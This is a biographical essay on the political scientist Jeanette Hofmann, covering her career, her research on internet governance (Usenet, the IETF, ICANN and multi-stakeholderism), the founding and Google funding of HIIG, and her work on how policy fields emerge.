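# Jeanette Hofmann: career and main works of a German scholar of internet governance

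## Education and career

Jeanette Hofmann is a German political scientist who has studied internet governance since the 1990s. She is Professor of Internet Politics at Freie Universität Berlin and heads a research group at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center (WZB), a publicly funded, non-university research institute. She was a founding director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. She also leads a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute, which the WZB and several partners have run since 2017 to study the networked society.

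Internet governance is the making and revising of the rules, standards and shared practices by which the internet runs. Governments do some of this work, and firms, engineers and civic groups do much of the rest. Domain names are one example. A web address leads reliably to one site only if nobody else holds the same name, so someone has to keep a single master list of endings such as .de and .org, decide whether to add new ones, and settle who manages each. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, does this job, and companies, technical specialists, government representatives and users' groups work out the rules there together. For a political scientist, this arrangement raises the long-standing question of what right a private corporation has to make such decisions and who can hold it to account.

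### The doctoral thesis

Hofmann did not start with the internet. Her doctorate, which Freie Universität awarded in 1992, dealt with technology policy in the German states. She published it a year later as a book of 274 pages, Hofmann's *Implizite Theorien in der Politik* (1993), or "Implicit Theories in Politics". (The book's subtitle refers to regional technology policy. In Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*, her staff profile, the thesis has "modernisation policy" there instead.)

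To explain government decisions, Hofmann asked how the people making them described the world, whereas political scientists usually ask who took part, how much power each side had, what each stood to gain and which party they belonged to. In *Implizite Theorien in der Politik* she argued that state programmes contain "implicit theories", assumptions about their subject matter that give a policy its sense. For example, suppose a state pays universities to pass technology on to local companies. Whoever designs the scheme has to rely on three hypotheses, each of which could be wrong: that technology is something a laboratory can finish and hand over, that the universities have it, and that the companies lack it and want it.

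The material for her thesis came from Berlin and from Baden-Württemberg, a south-western state with a large engineering industry. She had already written about both places in *Innovationsförderung in Berlin und Baden-Württemberg* (Hofmann 1991), a chapter in a volume on the industrial strategies of the German states. In the thesis, she compared the government's idea of technology with everyday practices in science, business and public administration, and with how people in each field saw themselves and the others. She interviewed academic researchers and business people. She found that German governments were supporting technology transfer, the movement of knowledge from universities into firms, based on a concept of technology that neither the firms nor the researchers shared.

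The wider argument draws on the sociology of knowledge, which studies how groups come to accept something as true. On this view, people acting in an ambiguous world can never appeal to objective knowledge, only to interpretations that seem plausible. Hofmann concluded that getting a majority to accept one interpretation of reality, and keeping it stable, is a form of political power and therefore open to criticism.

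Hofmann claimed that interpretation is an important part of policymaking and sometimes the decisive part. A sceptic could reply that interests come first and that officials adopt whichever description suits them, but her claim does not require denying that interests matter. The evidence supports the claim that interpretation is important better than the claim that it is sometimes decisive, because a study of two German regions can establish that such a mismatch exists, but hardly how often it decides what a government does.

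### Academic posts

Hofmann did this early research on technology policy at the WZB, but the university awarded the degree. The fullest record of those years is HIIG's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*, a curriculum vitae with entries up to 2015. After a post at the Otto-Suhr Institute, the political science institute of Freie Universität, she was a doctoral student from 1990 to 1992 in a WZB research unit on organisation and "technology genesis", or how new technologies come into being. Her chapter on Berlin and Baden-Württemberg appeared in 1991.

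She then left the WZB for the computer science department of the Technical University of Berlin, where she worked from 1993 to 1995. In 1995 she was also a visiting fellow in international and area studies at the University of California, Berkeley. HIIG gives no research topics for either post, so it is unclear exactly when she began studying the internet. *Wie hält ein Netz ohne Zentrale zusammen?* (Friedrich 2026), an announcement of a conference talk, dates her internet research from 1992. The media conference Medientage München, in *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*, puts the start in the mid-1990s. The later date fits her list of posts better, since her first post with "internet" in its name began at the WZB in 1995.

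The table uses information from Freie Universität Berlin where possible. The entries before 1995 come from HIIG, and the last one comes from the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*.

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1989 | Research fellow, Otto-Suhr Institute | Freie Universität Berlin |
| 1990–1992 | Doctoral student | WZB |
| 1993–1995 | Research fellow, computer science | Technical University of Berlin |
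| 1995 | Visiting research fellow | University of California, Berkeley |
| 1995–1999 | Member, project group "Kulturraum Internet" | WZB |
| 2000–2007 | Fellow and programme leader, internet governance | WZB |
| 2003–2004 | Interim professor of politics and communication | University of Duisburg-Essen |
| 2003–2006 | Member, research centre "Transformations of the State" | University of Bremen |
| 2007–2010 | Researcher, Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation | London School of Economics |
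| 2010–2013 | Member, research unit "Cultural Sources of Newness" | WZB |
| Since April 2012 | Director | HIIG |
| Since 2013 | Head of a research group | WZB |
| Since January 2014 | Honorary professor of internet politics | Berlin University of the Arts |
| Since January 2017 | Professor of Internet Politics | Freie Universität Berlin |
| Since September 2022 | Principal investigator, "Technology, Power and Domination" | Weizenbaum Institute |

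The two main records, from HIIG and Freie Universität Berlin, differ slightly. HIIG extends Hofmann's first WZB internet post to 2000 and divides the next into two roles, programme leader until 2003 and research fellow from 2004 to 2007. It also omits her post in Bremen. By Freie Universität Berlin's dates, she held posts at the WZB, in Duisburg-Essen and in Bremen at the same time. During those years, she also took part in United Nations meetings on internet governance.

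At German universities, an interim professor fills a chair for a limited time, and an honorary professor is an outside specialist who teaches without holding a chair. The Bremen centre was one of Germany's Collaborative Research Centres, which are large programmes of linked university projects. Hofmann belonged to its project on regulation and legitimation on the internet.

The WZB group that Hofmann has headed since 2013 goes by two names. HIIG lists only a project group called "The Internet Policy Field", while Freie Universität Berlin lists both that group and a research group called "Politics of Digitalization", with the same starting year. The research group probably grew out of the project group. A policy field is an area of politics with its own recognised problems, actors, laws and responsible offices, such as environmental policy.

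### The professorship

Hofmann became professor of *Internetpolitik* at Freie Universität Berlin about 25 years after her doctorate. The university translates the field as "Internet Politics" and the Weizenbaum Institute as "Internet Policy", because *Politik* covers both politics and policy. Her chair is in the Institute for Media and Communication Studies, part of the Department of Political and Social Sciences.

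Freie Universität Berlin lists teaching by Hofmann in fifteen terms between winter 2016/17 and winter 2024/25, nearly all of it for master's students. She taught internet and digital policy in five of those terms, more than any other subject. The most recent seminar dealt with current developments in national and international digital policy. In summer 2022 Hofmann asked in a course title what digital policy is and whether one can study it at all. Her first listed seminar examined ideas of democracy in the digital society, and she taught "Digitalisation and Democracy" in two later winters. She taught theories of the digital society in three more terms, and in summer 2024 she taught about the power that comes with control over communication.

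Artificial intelligence first appeared among Hofmann's courses with a seminar on AI and the question of societal control in summer 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. A year earlier she had taught a course on big data and the critique of algorithmic power. She taught a second AI seminar, "Artificial Intelligence and Society", in winter 2021/22. Two seminars in fifteen terms make AI a recurring interest within the professorship, but not its centre. Her recent research leans further towards AI and, according to Medientage München, focuses on disinformation and the regulation of platforms and AI.

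### Current posts

Hofmann heads the "Politics of Digitalization" research group at the WZB (acatech, 2025), and HIIG lists her as a research director. Medientage München gives her title as "Professor, Director, WZB/HIIG", which could suggest that she also directs the WZB. She does not, and both the accompanying text and the German academy of engineering's announcement of new members (acatech, 2025) separate the two roles.

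Most of the evidence suggests that she still holds all of these posts in late 2026, though this is less certain. Her Weizenbaum Institute profile, which includes an appointment from January 2026, lists the WZB group, the professorship and her own research group at the institute as current. HIIG still listed her among its directors in September 2026. *Media Council Begins Work Under Nathalie Wappler's Leadership* (2026), published in April by Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, the host of a new broadcasting council, describes her as a professor at Freie Universität. The journalist Helmut Hartung also described her that way in *Die Qualität im Blick*, in the May/June 2026 issue of the newspaper *Politik & Kultur*, and called her research director and founding director of HIIG.

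However, Freie Universität Berlin lists no seminar by Hofmann after winter 2024/25, and Friedrich, writing on 3 November 2026, mentioned only the Weizenbaum role as a current position. Neither is strong evidence that Hofmann has left the professorship. The seminar list has an earlier gap, from winter 2022/23 to summer 2023, in the middle of her professorship. Friedrich was writing a short notice for a talk Hofmann is due to give in Hanover in March 2027, and referred readers to the Weizenbaum profile for the rest of her career. Hofmann may have stopped or reduced her teaching while keeping the title.

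Hofmann may now share the leadership of her group at the WZB with the researcher Julia Pohle. *Dr. Julia Pohle*, an undated profile from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), describes Pohle as the group's co-head, but it may be out of date.

### Advisory work and recent appointments

Alongside these jobs, Hofmann has advised German public bodies for more than two decades. According to HIIG, she served on the academic council of the Federal Agency for Civic Education from 2002 to 2010, the last four years as deputy chair. From 2010 to 2013 she was an expert member of the Bundestag's inquiry commission on the internet and digital society, where outside specialists sit beside members of parliament. In 2018 and 2019, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, she chaired the independent commission that wrote the third federal report on civic engagement.

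Hofmann has been a member of acatech, an academy that advises government and the public on technology, since October 2025. Its more than 700 members work without pay. She was the only political scientist among the 27 new members acatech announced on 27 November 2025, most of whom were engineers and natural scientists in fields such as robotics, solar energy and biochemistry.

The other appointment is to Germany's new media council, for a term from January 2026 to December 2031. The council covers all of public broadcasting: the regional broadcasters that make up ARD, the television broadcaster ZDF, and Deutschlandradio, the parent of the national radio station Deutschlandfunk. Its members analyse, evaluate and recommend, as Bauhaus-Universität Weimar explained when the council began work on 14 April 2026, but they do not supervise the broadcasters. The Weizenbaum Institute's listing of the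 post as a supervisory position at Deutschlandfunk is therefore misleading about both the council's scope and its role.

Germany's federal states created the council by treaty. Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 26b Einsetzung eines Medienrates, Auftragsbericht*, it has six independent experts who are not bound by instructions. The broadcasters' oversight bodies elect four of them, and the heads of the state governments appoint two. Every two years the experts must report on how well the broadcasters as a whole fulfil their legal mandate. The criteria Hartung lists include who can access the programmes, who uses them, and what they contribute to public debate and opinion-forming.

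The members elected Nathalie Wappler, then the outgoing director of Swiss public broadcasting's German-language arm, as chair. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar names Hofmann as deputy chair, whereas Hartung names another member, the journalism scholar Annika Sehl. The university houses the council's office and published its announcement on the day of the vote, so its version is more likely correct. The council will have to rely on persuasion. If its experts find shortcomings, the broadcasters must discuss them and consider remedies, and the council will assess their response in its next report, but nobody can force them to change anything.

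## Studying and taking part in internet governance

### The "Kulturraum Internet" group

Hofmann did her early internet research in a WZB project group called "Kulturraum Internet" ("Cultural Space of the Internet"), which she founded with Sabine Helmers and Ute Hoffmann. The group formed in 1994, a year before her post in it began, according to Böhle's (1999) review of its main results, *Interaktionsraum Internet ... The Final Report*. The Technical University of Berlin, where she then worked, also took part. The Volkswagen Foundation funded the group's project from 1996 to 1998. Friedrich counts the group among the first social-science projects on the internet in Germany.

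The three researchers asked what holds a decentralised network together and how changes to it are organised. The internet consists of many separate networks whose owners have agreed to exchange data in the same way, and no central authority can order them all to change. Yet it kept changing in the 1990s without breaking apart, even as many businesses and members of the public joined what had been a network for scientists.

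To find out why, the group used ethnography, the anthropological method of studying a community by spending time in it. They hosted a mailing list on internet matters, followed engineers' discussions and interviewed people who had built the network. They wrote three case studies. The first was about Unix, the operating system that for a time ran on nearly all internet servers. The second was about the reform of the Internet Protocol, the rules for addressing data and passing it between networks. It followed this work within the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The third was about Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that began in 1979.

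*Monkeys, typewriters and networks* (Hoffmann and Hofmann, 2002), the essay that closed the series, contains some of the clearest results. In the 1970s, telephone companies planned a single public data network for each country. Under their standard, X.25, the operator's switching centres would control the flow of data. The internet's designers gave that job to the computers at either end of a connection and had the network between them do as little as possible. As a result, users could add new services without an operator's permission. Email was an early example. Researchers had built the ARPANET, the internet's American predecessor, to share scarce computing power, but by 1973, a year after the first emails between two of its sites, email made up three quarters of its traffic.

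Hoffmann and Hofmann treated this engineering dispute as a political one about whether a network's operators or its users govern the flow of information. Many of the internet's pioneers came from computer science and had never learned the telephone industry's ideas of how a network should work. Hoffmann and Hofmann credited them with little foresight and attributed much of their success to luck.

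Usenet is the most detailed example of people changing the rules with nobody in charge. In 1981, when it carried about 20 messages a day, some readers objected to dirty jokes in the group net.jokes. Users moved those jokes to a new group, net.jokes.q, with the "q" standing for "questionable taste". According to one participant, a secretary subscribed without knowing what the letter meant, and the secretary's company cut its Usenet connection. Users then deleted the new group because they had decided that offensive jokes caused less trouble when mixed in with the others. Three years later, a programmer gave readers "kill files", lists of names and words for their own software to filter out, so that each reader could avoid a message without anyone removing it for everybody else.

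A larger dispute followed when the administrators of some big sites, known as the "Backbone Cabal", sorted all the groups under a few headings, such as "rec" for recreation. They refused to create a group called rec.drugs and insisted on renaming a recipe group. In May 1987 the two administrators who had disagreed, John Gilmore and Brian Reid, met at a barbecue in California and agreed to pass along each other's messages under a new heading, "alt", where anyone could start a group on any subject. This took almost no programming. For more than a year, alt reached at most about 40% of Usenet. Then Reid created alt.sex, and within six months alt reached 80 or 90%.

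Hoffmann and Hofmann concluded from such cases that the same software can support different sets of social rules, and that coordination across the network needs the active agreement of each site. They attributed the internet's "cooperative anarchy" less to tolerance than to participants' realistic sense of how little cooperation they could expect from one another. The group's final report, published in English as *Internet... the final frontier* (Helmers, Hoffmann and Hofmann 2000), states the finding more generally: change on the internet is neither anarchic nor arbitrary, because individual preferences can add up to binding standards. The history of alt fits this finding, since each administrator decided only whether to carry the new groups, and enough did so to make alt a regular part of Usenet.

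The report also describes how growth had changed these arrangements. By summer 1998, Usenet carried 200,000 messages a day in more than 70,000 groups, too many for one set of rules. Sites were protecting themselves with firewalls and switching off Unix functions that had once let outsiders in. Commercial internet providers were taking over the allocation of network addresses, which had been a public good. This was concentrating control among providers, even though the technology for moving data remained decentralised. The researchers found that engineers at the IETF had increasing trouble making a standard binding on everyone, and that their technical choices favoured some interests over others. But the collapse many people had predicted did not happen, and the researchers thought the possibilities for communication were growing overall.

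Böhle praised the report but wanted to know more about what made the Unix and IETF cultures possible. The engineers saw themselves as independent, but someone was paying them, and the report says little about their jobs, whether they depended on their employers, or which companies gave them so much freedom. This is a serious gap in a study of what holds the internet together. If engineers could cooperate freely only because their employers allowed it, the arrangement was less self-sustaining than it looked from the inside. The 2002 essay covers some of the history, including how the US government funded the ARPANET and how Unix began at a telephone company's laboratory, but it does not answer Böhle's question about the engineers of the 1990s.

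### What counts as governance

The disputes over jokes and recipes involved no government and no law. Whether they count as governance depends on how the term is defined, a question Hofmann returned to with Christian Katzenbach and Kirsten Gollatz in *Between coordination and regulation* (2017). Equating governance with regulation leads researchers to look mainly at governments and formal organisations and miss much of what keeps the internet in order. But if the term covers every kind of coordination, even two people exchanging emails are governing the internet, and it no longer refers to anything specific.

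Hofmann and her co-authors therefore defined governance as "reflexive coordination". People mostly coordinate without thinking, through habits, standards and shared expectations. Governance begins at critical moments, when a routine stops working or somebody challenges it and the people involved have to reconsider how they coordinate. They defined regulation as a deliberate attempt by a public or private body to influence what others do.

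For example, Usenet users who posted to net.jokes and administrators who passed the messages on were only coordinating. Once readers objected, users had to discuss how to sort jokes, and by creating net.jokes.q and later deleting it they were governing Usenet. An example of regulation came at the end of 1995, when law enforcement authorities in Bavaria instructed a commercial online service to block its subscribers' access to certain newsgroups. The order set off protests across the internet, so regulation can itself bring on a critical moment.

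The definition usefully covers informal decisions without covering everything. It fits the Backbone Cabal less neatly, since the group's members were both rethinking a shared routine and imposing names on people who did not want them. It also directs attention to open disagreement. Users who dislike a rule but quietly put up with it never cause a critical moment, so a researcher who looks only for such moments could overlook the most effective forms of power.

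### From observer to participant

In the early 2000s Hofmann began to work inside the organisations she studied. One was the IETF, which has no membership fees and lets anyone take part. Its participants aim for "rough consensus", or broad agreement without a formal vote, and for software that demonstrably works. Growth had strained these procedures, and the IETF's chair set up an open working group to identify the problems. She belonged to the editorial group of this "problem statement" working group in 2003, according to *Hofmann, Jeanette*, a short biography from the Internet Governance Forum.

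A year later, she and Elwyn Davies edited *IETF Problem Resolution Process* (2004), a record of the group's discussions about remedies. It separates problems in the routine work of producing standards from problems in the IETF's basic structure. The working group agreed on how to improve the routine work but reached no consensus on structural reform, which the document refers back to the IETF's steering group.

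Hofmann still thought this a much better process than the one at ICANN, the corporation that manages the domain name system. She compared the two in *Open Ends*, an interview with Lovink during the UN summit of 2003–2005. ICANN's reform had started with a proposal from its president, and a board member had the job of carrying it out. Other groups could comment, but it was unclear how much their comments counted. Hofmann attributed the difference to what each organisation needed. The IETF cannot produce standards unless the industry takes part voluntarily, so it has to keep people motivated. ICANN described its own work as mere technical coordination, for which democratic participation seemed unnecessary.

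Her main complaint was about the representation of ordinary internet users. In 2000, ICANN held elections for "At Large" directors, who were to represent users on its board. Critics attacked the elections as unrepresentative, and the 2002 reform replaced the users' seats with a single non-voting liaison. Hofmann replied to Lovink that no worldwide election could be representative and that nobody had expected this one to be. The governments and companies involved in ICANN did not represent the whole world either, yet only the users lost their seats on these grounds.

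She saw this as part of a wider pattern in which international organisations invite civic groups to take part because their presence makes decisions look more open and legitimate. Once the groups accept a formal role, others question whom they represent and blame them for the lack of democracy they had come to correct. She added that the five At Large directors had hardly any influence on ICANN's policies while in office.

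Hofmann still took part in ICANN. In 2004 and 2005 she was a voting member of its nominating committee, which chooses some of the directors. In those years she worked on the UN World Summit on the Information Society, the first negotiations between governments to deal with internet governance. From 2004 to 2006 she co-coordinated the summit's civil society caucus on internet governance, in which civic groups worked out common positions. While in that role, she also represented civil society in the German government's delegation.

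The summit's negotiators disagreed about who should be in charge of the internet. Many developing countries wanted a larger role for a UN body such as the International Telecommunication Union. One reason, Hofmann told Lovink, was that internet telephony threatened the income of their national telephone monopolies. The US government, meanwhile, had the final say over the root, the master list of domain endings. Hofmann called this unacceptable in principle but fairly stable in practice, because Washington would never dare to switch off a major country's ending, such as .fr or .jp. Any replacement would have to be both more legitimate and equally cautious, which she considered hard to design. She wanted to divide authority over the root, names and addresses among several bodies, each made up of governments, companies and civil society. (The US government gave up its role in 2016.)

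This proposal drew on an argument about whether democracy can work beyond the nation state. Sceptics hold that it needs a common language, solidarity and a clearly defined electorate, none of which exists worldwide. Hofmann countered with the view that democracy has already changed once, when people adapted an idea from Greek city states to large territorial states, and could change again. Where no worldwide majority can form, decisions might rest on persuasion and compromise among those who choose to take part. But she thought ICANN's treatment of its users had shown that such a model also needs protection for minorities and limits on power like those in national constitutions.

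The summit ended in 2005 with a compromise between public and private control. Participants adopted the idea of a multi-stakeholder process, in which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society take part together. This compromise led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN conference that has met since 2006 to discuss internet policy without making binding decisions.

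### Mistaken hopes and a useful fiction

Hofmann had great hopes for the IGF and later for NETmundial, an international conference on the principles of internet governance held in São Paulo in April 2014, she said in *Is this Utopia?* (Züger 2016), an interview published by HIIG (which gives the year of the conference as 2013). By the time of the interview, she saw a similarity between these hopes and older ones. In the 1990s, she recalled, it had briefly seemed possible that the internet would become a space with its own rules, beyond the reach of national governments. Internet users did not consider this utopian. They were on one side of a "culture war" with the telephone industry, and supporting a free internet more or less implied rejecting state authority over it and believing in self-organisation.

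She said that some of the assumptions that had guided her thinking turned out to be "simply wrong". She did not list them, but the belief that the internet could escape the state must be one, since she then said she was now glad of competent and unbiased regulation that preserved the internet's openness. Her publications had been more cautious than these memories suggest. Hoffmann and Hofmann called the internet's design the greatest obstacle to political control of its content, but warned that the design would not guarantee the free flow of information for ever.

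*Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance* (Hofmann 2016) came out of this rethinking. It called the multi-stakeholder concept a fiction. In the working-paper version, Hofmann explained that a fiction gives coherence to a reality that is often messy and ambiguous. At an IGF meeting, for example, diplomats, company lobbyists, engineers and campaigners hold many separate conversations for different reasons. Describing these as the world's stakeholders jointly making policy from the bottom up gives them a plot and a purpose. Hofmann did not mean that the concept was a lie or that such processes did not exist.

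Hofmann then argues that the fiction is "performative", meaning that it helps to shape the world it describes. People who believe the story take goals and standards from it and try to meet them, even when full success is impossible. Using ICANN and the IGF as cases, she examines three such expectations: that everyone affected by a decision, anywhere in the world, will be represented, that international politics will become more democratic, and that including more people will lead to better results.

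She explained the reasons for each in a later chapter, *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (Hofmann 2020). Citizens have few ways to influence international rules, so people look to multi-stakeholder processes to include groups that governments ignore. Voters cannot remove foreign diplomats from office, so people expect these processes to provide another kind of accountability. Because negotiations between governments are slow and often lack expertise, they also hope companies and civic groups will contribute knowledge, skills and money.

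Hofmann noted that most case studies report disappointing results. One survey of partnerships for sustainable development found that most produced no new global rules and did little to include marginalised groups. She argued that the idea survives such findings because the faults of international politics are real and because the idea promises to extend national democracy, which people already value, to the rest of the world.

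Hofmann described ICANN's user elections long before she wrote about fictions, but they show how an unreachable ideal can have practical effects. No election could have represented all the world's internet users. But because people accepted representation as the standard, opponents could use it against the At Large directors, and users lost their votes on the board. The same ideal can also strengthen outsiders, since an organisation that claims to include everyone has to explain why it left somebody out.

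Multi-stakeholder processes may also be popular because they look open while leaving most of the power with the governments and companies that already have it. Hofmann had made a similar point to Lovink about international organisations and civic groups. This explanation is compatible with her account, because looking open is useful only if people already believe that decisions should be open. But it is hard to say how much of the processes' popularity comes from the story and how much from the interests it serves.

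Hofmann continued to take part in internet governance after calling the multi-stakeholder concept a fiction. She co-chaired the executive committee of NETmundial+10, the follow-up conference held in São Paulo in April 2024. Its participants agreed on guidelines for running multi-stakeholder processes, the kind of effort she had described in 2016 to bring the practice closer to the story told about it.

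## Building internet research in Berlin

### The founding of HIIG

When Hofmann returned to the WZB from London in 2010, Germany had no research institute for the internet and society. Harvard had had one since 1998, and there were others in Britain and Canada. In Berlin, the WZB, the Humboldt University and the Berlin University of the Arts decided to create one together. The Hans Bredow Institute, a media research institute in Hamburg, joined as a cooperation partner, and Google funded it.

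Each of the four institutions sent one researcher as a founding director. Google (2011) announced their names and subjects that July. Hofmann came from the WZB to work on internet governance and policy. Ingolf Pernice, a law professor at Humboldt University, covered constitutional law, and Thomas Schildhauer of the University of the Arts covered innovation and the economy. Wolfgang Schulz of the Hans Bredow Institute covered media governance.

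The institute opened in October 2011 with a symposium. Senges (2011), writing on Google's blog, reported 500 guests in the Humboldt University's main lecture hall. But HIIG did not yet exist as a legal entity. HIIG's *encore* (2016), an issue of the institute's research magazine, dates the legal founding to March 2012, which explains why Hofmann's directorship begins in April 2012. It also explains why sources disagree about the institute's age. HIIG (2025) counts from 2011, while IPEX's *CV Professor Jeanette Hofmann*, an undated biography from a website shared by the EU's parliaments, gives 2012. (The timeline in *encore* puts the opening in October 2012, but this must be a slip, since the same issue celebrates the institute's fifth anniversary in October 2016.)

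### Google's money

Google gave the institute 4.5 million euros for its first three years, after which the institute planned to look for other sponsors (Associated Press, 2011). The timing invited suspicion because a year earlier German politicians had attacked Google Street View, the company's photographic map of streets and houses, and Google had agreed to blur the homes of residents who objected. In *Google in Berlin* (2011), a report by Germany's international broadcaster DW, a Google spokesman admitted that the company had had "a bit of a rough ride". He rejected the word "appeasement" and called the institute a signal of commitment to Germany.

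A more serious objection than public relations was that Google had a commercial interest in data protection, copyright and net neutrality, all of which the institute was going to study. Ten years later, the British magazine *New Statesman* wrote that the companies researchers study are often also their main funders, and reported that HIIG had accepted almost 14 million euros from Google. Lovink (2021) copied the article to a mailing list.

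The founders had taken some precautions. Google's gift was unrestricted, so the company did not choose which projects it paid for. According to DW's *Internet research* (2011), the founders set up separate bodies for research and sponsorship and hoped that other donors would join. Google also promised an independent scientific advisory board. A Foundation for Internet and Society, whose main task is to support HIIG, followed in 2015.

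Hofmann told DW that Google would not object to findings critical of the company. She was less sure what the institute would become, but said the four directors were "determined to develop this into a proper research center". She thought it important for the German-speaking world to have one. Pernice joked that he was the one exploiting Google, and said he would go back to European law if the company ever disliked his work.

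These replies address the fear that Google would suppress unwelcome results more than the worry that its money might influence which questions researchers ask. Pernice could risk leaving because he had a university chair, but the six doctoral candidates who started in September 2012 had less to fall back on. HIIG did publish criticism of its sponsor's business, including an article in the 2016 issue of *encore* on the "failed dispute resolution system" of YouTube, which Google owns. The article is good evidence that researchers could criticise Google, but it doesn't show which topics they avoided.

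Jens Ohlig of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, agreed that Germany needed such an institute but feared that universities would point to "this Google Institute" and stop thinking about the internet themselves.

HIIG became less dependent on Google over time. By 2016 it had support from other companies, including Cisco and Vodafone's research institute, and project grants from federal ministries and public research funders. In 2019, other sources covered about half of its budget, according to HIIG's press release *Internet research in Germany supported by 4.5 Million* (2019). The release announced another 4.5 million euros from a non-profit subsidiary of Google, partly for a new laboratory on AI and society. Hofmann described this as the subsidiary's final donation and a basis for finding new partners. Google provided institutional funding for eleven years. Since 2025,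 according to HIIG's own history, that funding has come from the Joachim Herz Foundation, Stiftung Mercator and the Foundation Science and Democracy.

Hofmann's research programme at HIIG covered internet policy and governance. Its members in 2016 included Katzenbach and Gollatz, her co-authors on governance as "reflexive coordination". HIIG also publishes the journal *Internet Policy Review* and helped start a worldwide network of internet research centres, which now has more than 140 members. In 2016 the institute hosted the annual conference of the Association of Internet Researchers, with about 580 participants. In her editorial that year, Hofmann wrote that digitalisation was moving so fast that researchers had only just begun to think about how to track it systematically.

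### How a policy field begins

At the WZB, Hofmann turned from international forums to national politics. Her group there, first called "The Internet Policy Field", studied how internet regulation becomes an established part of national government, according to *Jeanette Hofmann*, a 2019 profile by the Berlin conference re:publica. The group later took the broader name "Politics of Digitalization", but its clearest theoretical argument came from its work on the original question.

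Hofmann made that argument with the political scientist Sebastian Haunss. Researchers had written a great deal about how policy fields work and change, but their explanations of how one begins were mostly limited to single cases. In *Entstehung von Politikfeldern* ("The Emergence of Policy Fields"), Haunss and Hofmann (2015) objected that a common definition of a policy field, which lists only its problems, actors, institutions and measures, leaves out politics. A school has a problem to solve (passing on knowledge), actors (teachers and pupils), an institution and a measure (lessons), but school policy exists only once people argue in public about what schools are for and who should pay for them.

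They concluded that a new policy field needs two processes at once. One is politicisation, in which people turn an issue into a public dispute and show that things could be done differently. The other is *Besonderung*, which they translate as "individuation", in which people successfully claim that the issue is distinct and that existing laws and offices can no longer deal with it. Both can fail. Officials may treat an issue as purely technical, or they may "subsume" it, handling it as a special case of something they already regulate. The table gives the four possible outcomes, with the German example for each.

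| | Subsumed under an existing field | Treated as distinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Little public dispute** | Administrators absorb the issue (broadband) | Special rules develop without a new field (net neutrality) |
| **Public dispute** | An existing policy field takes over the issue (copyright) | A new policy field can form (web blocking and its aftermath) |

For years, German authorities treated broadband expansion as a matter of competition and infrastructure. Internet providers built much of the network for business reasons, and few people outside the industry took an interest. This began to change in 2009, when the federal government announced a broadband strategy, which meant voters could blame it for slow connections.

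Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all data alike. The idea was distinct and had its own name, and a 2012 reform of telecommunications law gave the government power to protect it. But the debate stayed mostly among specialists, and officials presented the issue as one of competition between providers. In 2013, Deutsche Telekom announced data limits that would not apply to its own media services. A petition for net neutrality then gathered 50,000 signatures within days. Haunss and Hofmann still saw no critical public comparable to that in the United States.

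Copyright had the opposite problem. The fight over file sharing was loud from the start and helped a new party, the Pirates, win seats in several state parliaments, but both sides argued from existing principles. Rights holders wanted to extend the rules for physical goods to digital ones, and their opponents wanted to keep the familiar right to make private copies. A few activists proposed something new, charging all internet users a flat fee in return for free copying, but found hardly any political support.

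The case that came closest to creating a policy field began with a 2009 bill against images of child sexual abuse. The bill required internet providers to block websites on secret lists drawn up by the federal police. Opponents wanted the authorities to have the material deleted instead, and warned that a blocking system could later be used to censor other content. More than 130,000 people signed a petition against the bill. Parliament passed it anyway, but the government never applied the law, and parliament repealed it in 2011. The opponents also showed that they understood the internet better than the ministry did. Politicians of all parties concluded that regulating it required expertise they lacked.

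Haunss and Hofmann considered new policy fields rare because routine administration works against both conditions. Officials normally settle problems without public argument and under rules they already have. Disputes flare up and fade, and a field forms only if politicisation and individuation support each other for a long time. In 2015, about 25 years after the internet's beginnings, they still did not count German internet policy as an established field. Three ministries shared responsibility for it, and the authors left open whether a separate internet ministry would follow or one of the three would take over. (Germany created a federal ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation in 2025.)

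The argument is more useful for classifying outcomes than for predicting them. Haunss and Hofmann include public dispute in their definition of a policy field, so the claim that no field arises without it is partly true by definition. They also acknowledge that the smaller a field can be, the more often new ones appear. But the four cases do explain why issues arising from the same network had such different outcomes, which the spread of the technology alone can't explain.

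Hofmann's group held a workshop in November 2015 to compare explanations of how policy fields emerge. The results appeared in a WZB discussion paper, *Entstehung von Politikfeldern* (Bergemann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016), which covered changes inside government, networks, and the spread of ideas from one place to another. Hösl and Kniep then traced how internet policy units developed in the economics and interior ministries in *Auf den Spuren eines Politikfeldes* ("On the Trail of a Policy Field"). They used old organisation charts, official publications and interviews with civil servants, which can reveal institutional change even when the public isn't paying attention.

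### The Bundestag commission

Hofmann had taken part in some of the events she analysed. The dispute over web blocking led the Bundestag to set up its inquiry commission on the internet and digital society in March 2010. Opposition parties usually start such commissions to draw attention to a problem, but this one had cross-party support. Its 17 members of parliament and 17 outside experts had to examine how digitalisation was changing society and recommend what parliament should do. They divided the work among twelve project groups, broadcast their meetings online and invited the public to propose and discuss texts on a website.

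Hofmann was deputy chair of the copyright group. In her contribution to the Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013), the commission's final report, she wrote that she had wanted to set out the main controversies so clearly that anyone could find their position among them. She thought the group had succeeded. Schulz, also a member of the commission, was pleased that all sides had agreed on the basics of copyright, keeping the creator's exclusive rights but giving equal standing to other values, such as the growth of knowledge.

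Hofmann was much less happy with events from summer 2011 onward. The copyright group had asked for an outside study, and the commission approved it unanimously. Two meetings later, after the call for bids had gone out, the commission reversed its decision. She was certain that the pressure to do so had come from outside. She wrote that such interference pushed the experts' arguments aside in favour of majority votes. She was also annoyed that some members of parliament expected the experts to do most of the writing.

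Hofmann had hoped for a multi-stakeholder body whose members worked as equals, but found that not everyone shared this idea. She admitted that the public's proposals had hardly influenced her own work because she was too busy writing to study them. She later described multi-stakeholder processes in international organisations as a useful fiction, and she had already seen the same gap between ideal and practice in the Bundestag.

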